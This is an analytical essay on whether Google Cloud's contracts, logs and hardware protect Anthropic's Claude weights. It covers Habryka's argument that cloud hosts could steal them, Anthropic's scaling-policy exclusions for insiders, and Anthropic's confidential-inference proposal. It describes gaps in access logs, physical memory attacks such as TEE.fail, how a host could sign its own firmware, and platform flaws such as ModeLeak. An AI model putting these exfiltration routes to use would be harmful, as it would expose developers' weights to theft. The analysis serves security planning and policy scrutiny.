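Access Transparency, Access Approval and most of the security promises in Google's contracts protect Customer Data. Anthropic can rely on them for Claude's weights only if the weights count as Anthropic's Customer Data.

### What counts as Customer Data

The definition is in Google Cloud's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)*, the part of the customer contract that deals with data and security. It covers data "provided to Google by Customer or End Users" when they use the platform under the customer's account, and anything they derive from that data on the platform. It applies only if the customer's main agreement doesn't have its own definition. The two definitions are probably similar, since Google Cloud updated the one in its main terms in April 2023 to deal with derived data.

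Suppose a hospital asks Claude to summarise a discharge letter. The letter is Customer Data because the hospital provided it under its own account. The summary is also Customer Data because Google Cloud classifies AI-generated output that way in its Service Specific Terms, which add rules for individual products.

Claude's weights don't fit the definition of Customer Data. Anthropic had finished training the model before the hospital sent the letter, so the hospital neither provided the weights nor derived them from its own data. Google also promises to let customers export their Customer Data, so if the weights were the hospital's Customer Data, the hospital could ask Google for a copy of the model.

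The hospital's Access Transparency log has the same limit. It records staff access only to "content that you've uploaded", so a Google engineer who opened only the weights would not appear in it.

Google also promises to tell customers promptly if a breach of its security exposes their Customer Data. If a thief copied only the weights, Google wouldn't have to tell the hospital or any other company that calls Claude.

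The closest borderline case is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves. If a customer trained one on its own records, the adapter would probably count as derived data, but the underlying model still wouldn't.

### Google's contract terms on partner models

Google added a section on third-party models to its Service Specific Terms in February 2024, according to Google Cloud. The June 2026 version uses the term "Separate Offering" for any model or other product that Google makes available with its AI services under separate terms. Claude fits this description because customers must accept Anthropic's terms before using it.

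Google Cloud claims no ownership of Separate Offerings, except for any Google technology they contain. This is evidence that Google doesn't regard Claude as its own. But Google says this only "as between Customer and Google", in a contract that Anthropic doesn't sign when a hospital enables Claude. Google also disclaims all liability for the customer's use of such models.

One rule in these terms directly protects weights by barring customers from reverse engineering an AI service or extracting components of the service or its models. Google can suspend customers on suspicion alone. But this rule is the hospital's promise to Google, so it doesn't restrict anyone at Google.

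The rules against imitating a model protect Google more than its partners. Customers may not use the output of an AI service to build or improve models similar to Google's, but the rule doesn't mention models similar to a partner's. Google also bans customers from using its AI services to develop competing products, but it exempts Vertex AI customers who don't use a Google-trained model. A customer that uses only Claude therefore has to check Anthropic's terms to see whether it may train a rival to Claude.

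The same terms restrict Google's own access to some models. If a customer modifies a Google model with its own data, the customer gets sole access to the modified version, and Google may not "access or use" it, even after the contract ends. Read literally, this would stop Google from running the model for the customer, so Google presumably means use for its own purposes. Google is evidently willing to make a public promise about weights that a customer helped create, but it makes no similar promise about Separate Offerings.

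In the partner-specific section of these terms, "partner" means a company that resells Google Cloud, not one that supplies a model, such as Anthropic.

Google makes weaker promises for models in preview, such as Grok and Jamba, even about the customer's own data. Unless Google states otherwise, its data processing addendum doesn't apply to previews, and Google limits its liability to $25,000 or less. A hospital that sends its letter to Grok should check which promises still apply.

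### The weights as a part of Google's service

One way to read the documents is that Claude's weights are an internal component of a Google service, like the software that routes requests. On that reading, Google would tell customers about access to their own data but not about access to the weights.

Google seems to treat the managed Claude service as part of its own platform. Google Cloud says the platform handles computing capacity, scaling and failover for the model, and that its security certifications still apply when customers call partner models through the managed API. The addendum excludes other companies' products from "Google Cloud Platform" unless Google has incorporated them into it. It also excludes any product in a list of third-party terms, which covers products from Red Hat, Microsoft and Nvidia but doesn't name Claude.

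Anthropic's ownership of the weights isn't a strong objection to treating them as part of Google's service, because a service can contain components that belong to someone else. A stronger objection is that Anthropic seems unlikely to hand over its most valuable property without a right to be told if it is stolen. But that suggests only that Anthropic negotiated this right in another agreement, not that the weights are Customer Data under the hospital's contract.

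For Anthropic-managed Claude, this reading hardly works, because the weights are a component of a service that Anthropic operates.

### Anthropic as a Google Cloud customer

Anthropic could also be the customer. If it uploads the weights to storage in its own Google Cloud project, it has provided data to Google through the platform under its own account, as the definition requires. The weights are also "content that you've uploaded" if "you" means Anthropic. Google's terms have a category for this, the "Customer Model", which includes a model that a customer owns and uploads to Google's AI services.

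Anthropic would then have the same rights over the weights as the hospital has over its letter:

- Google may let its staff access the weights only as strictly necessary to follow Anthropic's instructions.
- Google must notify Anthropic promptly if a breach exposes the weights.
- Google must delete the weights within 180 days after Anthropic deletes them, unless the law requires Google to keep them.
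- Anthropic can read the reports of an independent auditor who checks Google's security at least once a year.
- Anthropic can use Access Transparency and Access Approval wherever they support the service that holds the weights.

These rights protect a partner's weights less than they appear to. Google has up to 180 days to delete a file, but a thief with a fast network link could copy it in minutes. Google lets customers carry out their own inspections only where privacy law requires it. Privacy law protects personal data, which model weights mostly aren't, so Anthropic would probably have to rely on the auditor Google appoints. Google also copies Customer Data to several data centres by default, which is good for a hospital's records but gives someone trying to steal weights more places to try.

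This reading is probably right for Anthropic-managed Claude, because Anthropic runs its own software on Google's infrastructure, much like any other company that rents servers there. But given the size of its deals with Google, Anthropic might get its capacity through a separate arrangement outside the standard platform. Neither company has published which account or project holds the weights.

The standard contract doesn't fit Google-managed Claude well. Google promises to process a customer's data only to provide, secure and monitor that customer's services, or as the customer otherwise instructs. When Google runs Claude for the hospital, it uses Anthropic's data to serve a different customer. Anthropic could authorise this, because the addendum allows further written instructions, but the two companies would have to agree on something beyond the standard terms.

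Access Transparency logs also have gaps. They don't cover automated systems or Google employees who get permission through Anthropic's own IAM policy. If Anthropic keeps the weights file in its own storage and lets Google's serving system load it, the logs don't record the loading. A second copy is then in the memory of a server that Google runs, outside Anthropic's project.

The contract should still cover that second copy, because the definition depends on who provided the data, not where it is now. But an Access Transparency entry has to name a project or some other resource, and it isn't clear that Google would connect a server's memory with Anthropic's project. Anthropic could therefore have no record of who copied the weights from memory, even if it had a good record of who opened the stored file.

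### A private contract

Google and Anthropic almost certainly have a private contract for Google-managed Claude. Google sells access to Anthropic's model, so the two must have agreed on prices, payment and the right to run it. The standard terms allow for such a contract, since a customer's main agreement can replace the definition of Customer Data.

Such a contract could be much better for Anthropic than the standard terms. It could specify which machines may hold the weights, require Google to report any access within hours, let Anthropic inspect the systems and make Google pay a large sum for a leak. Or it could leave security to Google's judgment and limit damages to a small fraction of what the weights are worth. Anthropic needs Google's computers and Google profits from Anthropic's growth, so it isn't obvious which company had the stronger bargaining position.

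A private contract doesn't seem to be among the exhibits to Anthropic's stock market filing. This is the main evidence that no such contract exists, but it is weak because companies going public don't have to file every commercial agreement.

A private contract is compatible with either of the other readings. Under it, Anthropic could be an ordinary cloud customer for the weights, with some extra rights, or the weights could be a component of Google's service, with Google required to report any access to them. For Google-managed Claude, Google most likely handles the weights as part of its own service and owes Anthropic whatever the private contract requires. For Anthropic-managed Claude, Anthropic is probably a cloud customer with a heavily negotiated version of the standard contract.

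### An engineer debugs a server

Suppose a server in Belgium that runs Opus 5.5 for Google-managed Claude keeps failing and returning errors to customers. A Google engineer logs in and saves a copy of the server's memory to look for the fault. The copy contains some of Claude's weights and the discharge letter from the hospital in Ghent.

The table shows who would learn that the engineer had access to the weights. The last column covers a hypothetical case in which a similar fault affects a server for Anthropic-managed Claude.

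| Reading | Google-managed Claude | Anthropic-managed Claude |
|---|---|---|
| The weights are part of Google's service | Nobody outside Google | Doesn't fit this service |
| Anthropic is a Google Cloud customer | Anthropic, if Google's logs cover the copy in memory | Anthropic, if Google's staff access its content |
| A private contract decides | Anthropic, if the contract requires it | Anthropic, if the contract requires it |

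The hospital might get an Access Transparency entry because the engineer saved a patient's whole letter. Google could argue that the engineer was looking for a fault and didn't target Customer Data, so one of the exceptions applies. But saving a whole letter is much more intrusive than looking up a statistic about many customers' data, so the hospital would have a good case. Even so, the entry would concern the hospital's project and wouldn't mention the weights, and Anthropic wouldn't see it.

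Even if Anthropic were the customer and had turned on Access Approval, it might not be able to stop the engineer, because Google can approve its own requests during an outage. If Anthropic used one of the stricter packages that prevent Google from doing this, customers using Claude might have to wait for Anthropic to respond before Google could repair the server.

With Anthropic-managed Claude, Google's engineer has less reason to look at the memory, because Anthropic's engineers would investigate a fault in the serving software and Google could replace a machine with faulty hardware. Access Transparency records only what Google's staff do, so an Anthropic engineer who saved the same copy wouldn't appear in it.

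Google should have its own record in every case, because it says in the addendum that it logs access to its systems "to create an audit trail for accountability". Google's security team could therefore notice an engineer who saved far more memory than the fault required, but Anthropic would depend on Google to report this.

### Protection by construction and by promise

Titan checks a server's firmware before the server starts, whatever data the server will hold. This protection comes from how Google builds and runs its machines, so it works the same way for Claude's weights as for a customer's files. Log entries and breach notices depend on Google's promises, because Google has to know which customer to send them to.

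| Protection | Does it depend on who owns the data? | Does it cover Claude's weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Boot checks | No | Yes, on servers that have them |
| Encryption of disks and network traffic | No | Almost certainly |
| Erasing old disks | No | Almost certainly |
| Limits on who can log in to servers | Partly | Yes, on servers that also process prompts |
| Access Transparency and Access Approval | Yes | Only if Anthropic is the customer |
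| Breach notices and deletion deadlines | Yes | Only if Anthropic is the customer or has a private contract that includes them |
| Damages after a leak | Yes | Only under a contract with Anthropic |

Some wording in the addendum supports this division. It describes erasing "disks containing data" and doesn't limit this to Customer Data. At least two independent validators confirm that each disk is empty before it leaves the building. If Google can't erase a disk, it stores the disk until it can destroy it. An old disk that held Claude's weights should go through the same process.

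Google's limits on who can log in partly protect the weights. Google promises to keep unauthorised people out of "systems used to process Customer Data" and to give only a limited number of staff access to its production servers. The server in Belgium processes the hospital's letter, so Google's promise to the hospital also restricts who can reach the weights on that server. Anthropic benefits from this but normally couldn't sue Google for breaking a promise to the hospital. The promise also might not apply to a storage system that holds only model weights, because that system processes no customer's prompts.

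Google can also change how it builds its machines. It promises customers not to materially reduce the security of its services, but a customer such as a hospital would have little reason to complain if Google moved the stored weights to less secure machines and kept the customer's prompts safe. Without its own contract with Google, Anthropic might not find out about the move.

Damages for a broken promise might compensate Anthropic for lost business, but they can't get the weights back from a thief. The best protection for Anthropic would be a contract that requires specific hardware protections and lets Anthropic verify them remotely, as Apple does for its own software on Google's servers. The contract would stop Google from quietly removing the protections, which would themselves make theft less likely.

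### Public statements about partners' weights

Google makes no promise to partners about their weights in its data processing addendum, in the product terms on model ownership and Separate Offerings, or in its guide to partner models. It also doesn't mention one in its summaries of changes to its terms from October 2022 to July 2026, although most of those summaries are only a line long.

Such a promise could also appear in the agreement that companies sign to sell through Google's marketplace, or in the documentation for partner models that customers deploy in their own projects. The documentation seems more likely, because the customer administers the project where the model runs, and a partner would want to know what stops the customer from copying the weights.

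Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* is a separate contract for Google's own software on customers' premises. Google also explicitly says that TPU 8tx, which some customers will install in their own data centres, protects model weights.

Amazon offers a similar choice to Google's. According to Digital Watch's *Anthropic launches Claude Platform on AWS with managed AI agent tools*, Amazon processes the data for Claude on Bedrock, its own AI platform, within its own boundary. AWS (2026) says Anthropic operates the newer Claude Platform on AWS and processes customer data outside that boundary. Amazon's labels, like Google's for its two Claude services, describe who handles the customer's data and don't mention the weights.

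## Whether Google itself could take the weights

Google's managers could probably obtain Claude's weights if they decided to. None of the hardware protections Google has publicly described would stop them, and the contracts only deter them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, argued this publicly and in detail in November 2025, and two Anthropic employees answered him.

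### Habryka's argument

Habryka argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own security policy by running Claude in other companies' data centres. He had sent Anthropic most of the argument privately a month or two earlier, and published it when Microsoft announced that it would host Claude too. It goes like this:

1. An AI company's weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them.
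2. Claude's weights are in many ordinary Google, Amazon and Microsoft data centres, because customers can call Claude in many of those companies' regions.
3. If a senior executive at one of these hosts wanted the weights, the host's own people would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
4. A competent team with that much access could extract the weights without much difficulty.
5. Anthropic had promised to be well protected against corporate espionage teams, and had made no exception for teams at its hosts.
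6. Anthropic was therefore probably not keeping its promise.

The claim about hosts is close to true by definition, since a thief can choose the weakest place that holds a copy. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also confirms, at least in outline, where the copies are. It lists Vertex AI, Amazon's Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure as places where the company offers Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Habryka's word "ordinary" is less certain. He assumed that the machines have none of the extra precautions of government clouds, and doubted that Anthropic has its own cameras there or entry records that the host can't alter. Neither Google nor Anthropic has said whether he is right.

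People in the discussion disagreed most about physical access. A defender of the cloud companies pointed to Amazon's Nitro System, which Amazon designed so that no employee, however senior, can log in and read customers' data. The security consultancy NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps in that claim. Habryka replied that the design doesn't protect against people who can open the machine and attach equipment to it. He thought a "mildly sophisticated" team could get unencrypted weights out of a typical server running Claude.

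Habryka seems right about this, even for some machines with Confidential Computing. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that defeated the protections of Intel's and AMD's confidential machines using equipment that cost less than $1,000 and attached to a server's memory. Both companies consider physical attacks like this outside what the technology is meant to stop, and a host can spend as long as it likes with its own machines.

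### Whether Google's staff are "insiders"

The promise was in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing severe risks from its models. The policy applied a set of safeguards called ASL-3, covering misuse and the theft of weights, to more capable models. In version 2.2, then in force, Anthropic promised to check that it was "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers it listed included criminal hackers, terrorists, "corporate espionage teams" and "internal employees".

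It also excluded some attackers:

- state programmes that specifically target Anthropic;
- about ten non-state actors with the resources of a state, who can develop new attacks using flaws nobody else knows about;
- "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders".

Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its security commitment on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released its first model under ASL-3. It defined them as people who have standing access to "systems that process model weights" or can ask for temporary access. If Google's staff count as insiders, the commitment for that model did not cover many of the people Habryka was worried about.

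Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied first. "We do extend ASL-3 protections to all of our deployment environments", he wrote. He said this included clouds, but that he couldn't discuss specific partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant that no host could extract the weights even with its executives' support. According to Habryka, Clinton answered briefly that the May revision, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

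Clinton's two answers are compatible, but the second makes the first much less reassuring. Anthropic may well apply the same controls at Google as elsewhere, but if Google's executives are out of scope, Anthropic never claimed that those controls would stop them.

Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, also told Habryka that the scenario was out of scope. Karnofsky thought it natural to call anyone with authorised access an insider, whoever employs them, and cited the US cybersecurity agency CISA in support. Habryka objected that this would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, while readers of the policy would expect it to exclude 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights, and thought the partners had fewer such people than Anthropic had insiders.

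Karnofsky then narrowed his position, writing that he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights and wasn't sure why the policy referred more broadly to systems that process them. On this reading, a Google technician who can touch the server but isn't authorised to access the weights is still in scope. Karnofsky's impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against such people, though he said he didn't know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls.

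So it isn't clear whether Anthropic considers a Google executive who orders a theft to be out of scope, or in scope but unable to succeed. Karnofsky's remarks are the closest thing to a public statement that some people at cloud companies are authorised to access Claude's weights. But he was rejecting a high estimate rather than describing the arrangements, and he didn't name a company or give a number.

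Habryka's reading is supported by a clause in the policy that required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard even in "a third-party partner's environment". This suggests that Anthropic saw its hosts as outside parties whose security it had to check, rather than as part of its own workforce. Habryka also asked several people and two language models, and reported that all their answers supported his reading. This is weaker evidence because he chose whom to ask and how to word the question.

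The exclusion for about ten non-state actors is a bigger problem for his argument. Habryka replied that stealing the weights wouldn't require any unknown flaws, and that a list that included Google and Amazon would soon have more than ten names. But the policy excludes actors based on their capabilities, regardless of what a particular theft requires. The case for including Google is at least as strong as for any other private company, because it has a well-known team, Project Zero, whose job is to find unknown flaws in other companies' software.

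Habryka's claim that Google could take the weights is therefore stronger than his claim that Anthropic broke its promise. He mainly wanted the policy to mean what it appeared to mean. He didn't think hosting Claude this way was especially reckless, and said he wasn't even sure better security at Anthropic would be good for the world.

### How Anthropic's policy has changed since

Three months later, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February and relies on published risk reports and a safety roadmap. Version 3.1, released in April, kept that structure. Anthropic still uses the term ASL-3 but has dropped some of the detailed requirements behind it, which it found too rigid.

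| Date | Attackers in scope | Attackers out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025, policy version 2.2 | Criminals, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, employees, untargeted state attacks | Targeted state attacks, about ten very capable non-state actors, sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026, risk report | Most non-state attackers, including corporate espionage, and unsophisticated insiders | The same three groups |
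| August 2026, risk report | Cybercriminals, hacktivists, corporate espionage | Sophisticated insiders, states with new attack methods |

The exclusions have barely changed, but the commitment is weaker, so it would be harder to accuse Anthropic of breaking it. In 2025 Anthropic committed to evaluating whether it was highly protected. In February 2026 it wrote that its ASL-3 safeguards "aim to be" highly protective, and that stopping sophisticated insiders and the most capable states "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

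Karnofsky had said he would argue for clearer wording in the next version. The February report repeats the old definition of a sophisticated insider almost word for word, including the reference to systems that process weights, and leaves unclear whether the definition covers a host's staff. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed five sets of changes to the policy since February. Their headings cover subjects such as weapons, automated research and redactions, but not weight security.

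### What Google controls

The list of threats in Google's Titanium document is similarly limited, because all three kinds of attacker it describes are working against Google. If Google's management wanted the weights, the people who run the defences would be working for the attacker.

When a server starts, Titan rejects any firmware that Google hasn't signed, which would stop a rogue technician from installing a version that copies memory. If Google signed that version, Titan would accept it, and the systems that admit machines to the network would let the server join. Google requires several people to approve the use of its most important keys, but that rule only guards against one of them acting alone. If Google ordered all of them to approve, they could block the use of the key only by refusing the order or reporting it.

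| Safeguard | Who controls it | Effect if Google were the thief |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware signatures | Google | Little, because Google can sign what it likes |
| Admission of machines to the network | Google | Little |
| Guards, cameras and entry records | Google | Little, although more people would have to know |
| Logs of staff access | Google | Little, unless an outsider holds a copy |
| Memory encryption in AMD, Intel and Nvidia chips | The chip makers, on machines Google owns | Some, but weak against physical attacks |
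| A decryption key that Anthropic releases only to approved software | Anthropic, if it has such a key | Considerable, until the weights are in use |

Only the last two depend on anyone outside Google, and neither company has said whether they apply to Claude.

Google designed Titanium so that customers who trust Google don't also have to trust each of its employees. No customer could expect a chip that Google makes, programs and installs to protect them from Google itself.

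A few people at Google may already know some useful details of Claude's design, with Anthropic's agreement. Google operates the servers that run Google-managed Claude, and its engineers probably need to know roughly how large the model is and how it is divided across chips to run it well. The full weights would reveal much more and would let Google run the model without Anthropic's safeguards or limits.

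### What a theft would cost Google

Habryka himself thought a theft unlikely. In November 2025 he estimated about a 6% chance that Google, Amazon or Microsoft would consider one worth attempting within a year, and about a 50% chance that at least one of them had a team capable of it. That year has now passed, but there is little evidence of whether he was right, because a successful thief would keep the theft secret.

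He also gave an example, about Microsoft, of when a theft might pay. Suppose that 30% of a company's value depends on having the best AI model, that stealing a rival's weights makes this 10 percentage points more likely, and that the chance of being caught is 10%. The arithmetic is simple:

```
expected gain = 30% × 10% = 3% of the company's value
expected loss = 10% × (loss if caught)
break-even loss = 3% / 10% = 30% of the company's value
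```

The theft would then be worthwhile unless getting caught cost the company more than 30% of its value. Habryka wrote that the bet didn't look good yet, but that it could within months.

If the example is meant to describe a real decision by a company like Google, I would doubt the 10% chance of being caught more than any other figure in it.

Several people would have to help take the weights, and more would have to use them, since a stolen model is of no value to Google until its researchers work with it. Any of them could report the theft, even years later from another job. Habryka, however, compared such a theft to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which stayed hidden for about six years. The fraud cost Volkswagen more than 30 billion euros, and some of its managers went to prison.

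The entrepreneur Max Hodak objected to Habryka that such a theft would be a felony and that no executive would treat it as a business calculation. US law allows up to ten years in prison for stealing trade secrets. A court can also fine a company up to three times the value of the secret, including the research costs the company avoided. If a court valued one Claude model at a hypothetical $5 billion, the fine could reach $15 billion. Google's parent company, Alphabet, could pay that from its annual profit of more than $100 billion. Prison is probably the stronger deterrent, because the executives would serve the sentences themselves while the shareholders got most of the gain.

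Stealing the weights would also put a lot of Google's business at risk. Anthropic owes Google more than $120 billion for computing and might be able to cancel if Google stole from it. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at $895.4 billion, so Google's known share is only about a seventh and Anthropic has other suppliers. Kahn reports that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while its own commitments are fixed. If a theft drove customers away from Claude, Anthropic could therefore be less able to pay Google.

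If Google took Claude's weights, its other customers would have reason to distrust it. OpenAI and Apple both run AI systems in Google's data centres, and neither could be confident that Google would treat its secrets better than Anthropic's. In return, Google would get a copy of a model that Anthropic would probably replace within months, and Google already has a strong model of its own.

These consequences make a deliberate theft by Google unlikely at present. They would deter Google less if it believed that a short lead in AI would win it the whole market.

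They would also do little against a government order. If a court or an intelligence agency lawfully compelled Google to hand over the weights, Google would not be committing a crime and could tell its other customers that it had no choice. It might not be allowed to tell Anthropic. If Anthropic held the decryption key, the government would probably have to approach Anthropic as well, or make Google copy the weights from a running machine.

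### Rogue employees and customers

There is better evidence about attackers with fewer resources than Google. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded confidential files to a personal account for about a year, starting in May 2022. According to US prosecutors, he took more than 2,000 pages about the computers Google uses to train and run AI models, including the design of its TPUs, its GPU systems and the software that coordinates thousands of chips. Meanwhile, he was working with one Chinese technology company and founding another.

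Google found out in December 2023, about 19 months after the first upload. Prosecutors also said a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building that month, so that he appeared to be at work in the United States while he was in China. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

The case shows that one employee got a large amount of valuable AI material out of Google without anyone noticing for more than a year, and that an entry record can be false. It didn't involve model weights, which would be harder to take in the same way. Two thousand pages fit into a few megabytes, whereas Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte" and limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. At one gigabit per second, a three-terabyte file would take nearly seven hours to copy, giving monitoring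 systems time to react. Anthropic doesn't say whether such limits apply on Google's servers.

In November 2024, Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, published two flaws in Vertex AI under the name ModeLeak. One let a user with limited permissions reach far more of a project's data than intended. The other let a malicious model, once deployed, copy the other models in the same project, including adapters that a customer had trained on its own data. Google fixed both flaws before publication.

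Unit 42 reported a related problem in 2026 with the Vertex AI service for running AI agents. An agent had broad permissions by default, which the researchers used to read a customer's stored files and download some of Google's private software packages. Google clarified the permissions in its documentation and recommended that customers give each agent an account with narrower permissions.

Neither study's attack reached the weights of Claude or of any other partner model. The models in ModeLeak belonged to the customer and were in the customer's own project, where Claude's weights aren't stored. Both attacks required the attacker to run code on the platform, which someone who only calls Claude can't do. But the attack in the 2026 study crossed from a customer's project into material that Google keeps for itself, which is some reason for caution about the boundary between the two.

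Access to an Anthropic model has leaked through a supplier. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how contractors at data-labelling companies obtained a key in April that gave them access to Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning of it. The contractors could send prompts to the model but didn't get its weights, and Google's cloud seems to have played no part.

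Excluding insiders from the threats ASL-3 covers may also weaken its protection against outsiders. Criminal hackers often start by taking over the account or computer of someone who already has access. If Anthropic's measures can't stop a Google engineer with access to the weights, they may not stop a criminal group that controls that engineer's computer, even though Anthropic includes criminal groups among the threats ASL-3 covers.

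### What Anthropic reports about hosted weights

Anthropic first described its ASL-3 measures in a 2025 report. Anthropic wrote that the measures protect weights against non-state attackers and include limits on outgoing data, control of the software on employees' devices, and a rule that two people must authorise access. By February 2026 it listed ten controls, several of which are hard to apply to a service that Google operates.

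Anthropic says that only approved devices managed by Anthropic can log in to systems containing model weights. This rule probably covers only the systems that Anthropic itself administers, and Google probably has its own equivalent. If the rule also covered the servers that run Google-managed Claude, Google's engineers couldn't log in to them, since they presumably use Google's devices. That would be a strong protection against a rogue employee, but it would make the servers difficult for Google to repair.

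Anthropic also blocks writing weights to storage "outside our security perimeter". Anthropic must have some way to send them to Google, so either the perimeter includes part of Google's cloud or the rule has an exception. It is easier to believe that the ten controls apply to Anthropic-managed Claude, because Anthropic runs the software.

Anthropic is more candid about hosts in its August report. According to ai.rud.is, it warns that weights become harder to protect as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security is at different stages of development. It doesn't seem to rank the providers, so Google's security could be the best or the worst among them. Anthropic also expects attackers to improve, and expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as it closes off other ways of getting an unrestricted model, such as distillation. It says no leading AI developer, itself included,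 can currently stop the most capable states and insiders.

In August, Anthropic again listed ten controls, six of them with caveats, but it redacted the caveats and didn't say which controls they apply to. One caveat could be that a control doesn't apply at cloud providers, but outsiders can't tell. Anthropic has a fair reason not to publish a list of its weaknesses.

According to the August report on ai.rud.is, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights and differ only in the separate programs that block dangerous requests. Google therefore holds the weights of Mythos 5 wherever it runs Fable 5.

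Anthropic's stock market filing has more information about who controls the company than about who can access its models. Anthropic states on the cover that its founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and that an independent trust generally elects a majority of the directors. Google's shares generally carry no votes, so Google can't use its stake to vote itself access to the weights. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists ten main takeaways from the filing, on subjects such as governance, profits and computing costs, but none is about theft by a cloud provider.

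### Anthropic's proposal for confidential inference

Anthropic has proposed a technical answer to much of Habryka's argument. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), which Anthropic wrote with the security company Pattern Labs, describes how a model could run on a host's machines without the host being able to read the weights or the prompts. The weights arrive encrypted. A protected environment on the server proves, through attestation, which hardware and software it is running, and a key service releases the decryption key only if both are on an approved list. The software that handles the decrypted weights must be small enough to inspect and come from a build process that no single person can alter. If the AI chips lack their own protection, the design extends trust to them from a protected processor. This is weaker because the weights are then readable in the chips' memory.

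Under this design, Google could still refuse to run the model, but it couldn't secretly substitute its own software as long as Anthropic controlled the approved list and the keys. Physical attacks would remain possible, and the paper treats them as a risk to reduce because current hardware doesn't eliminate it. Habryka inferred from the paper that existing data centres fall short of what Anthropic wants. That is reasonable, though companies also publish designs they have partly built.

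Neither company has documented using this design for Claude on Google Cloud. The components it needs are becoming available, since Google already lets Apple control the software on confidential machines in its data centres and has announced TPUs with similar protections. Anthropic could already be using some of these components without saying so.
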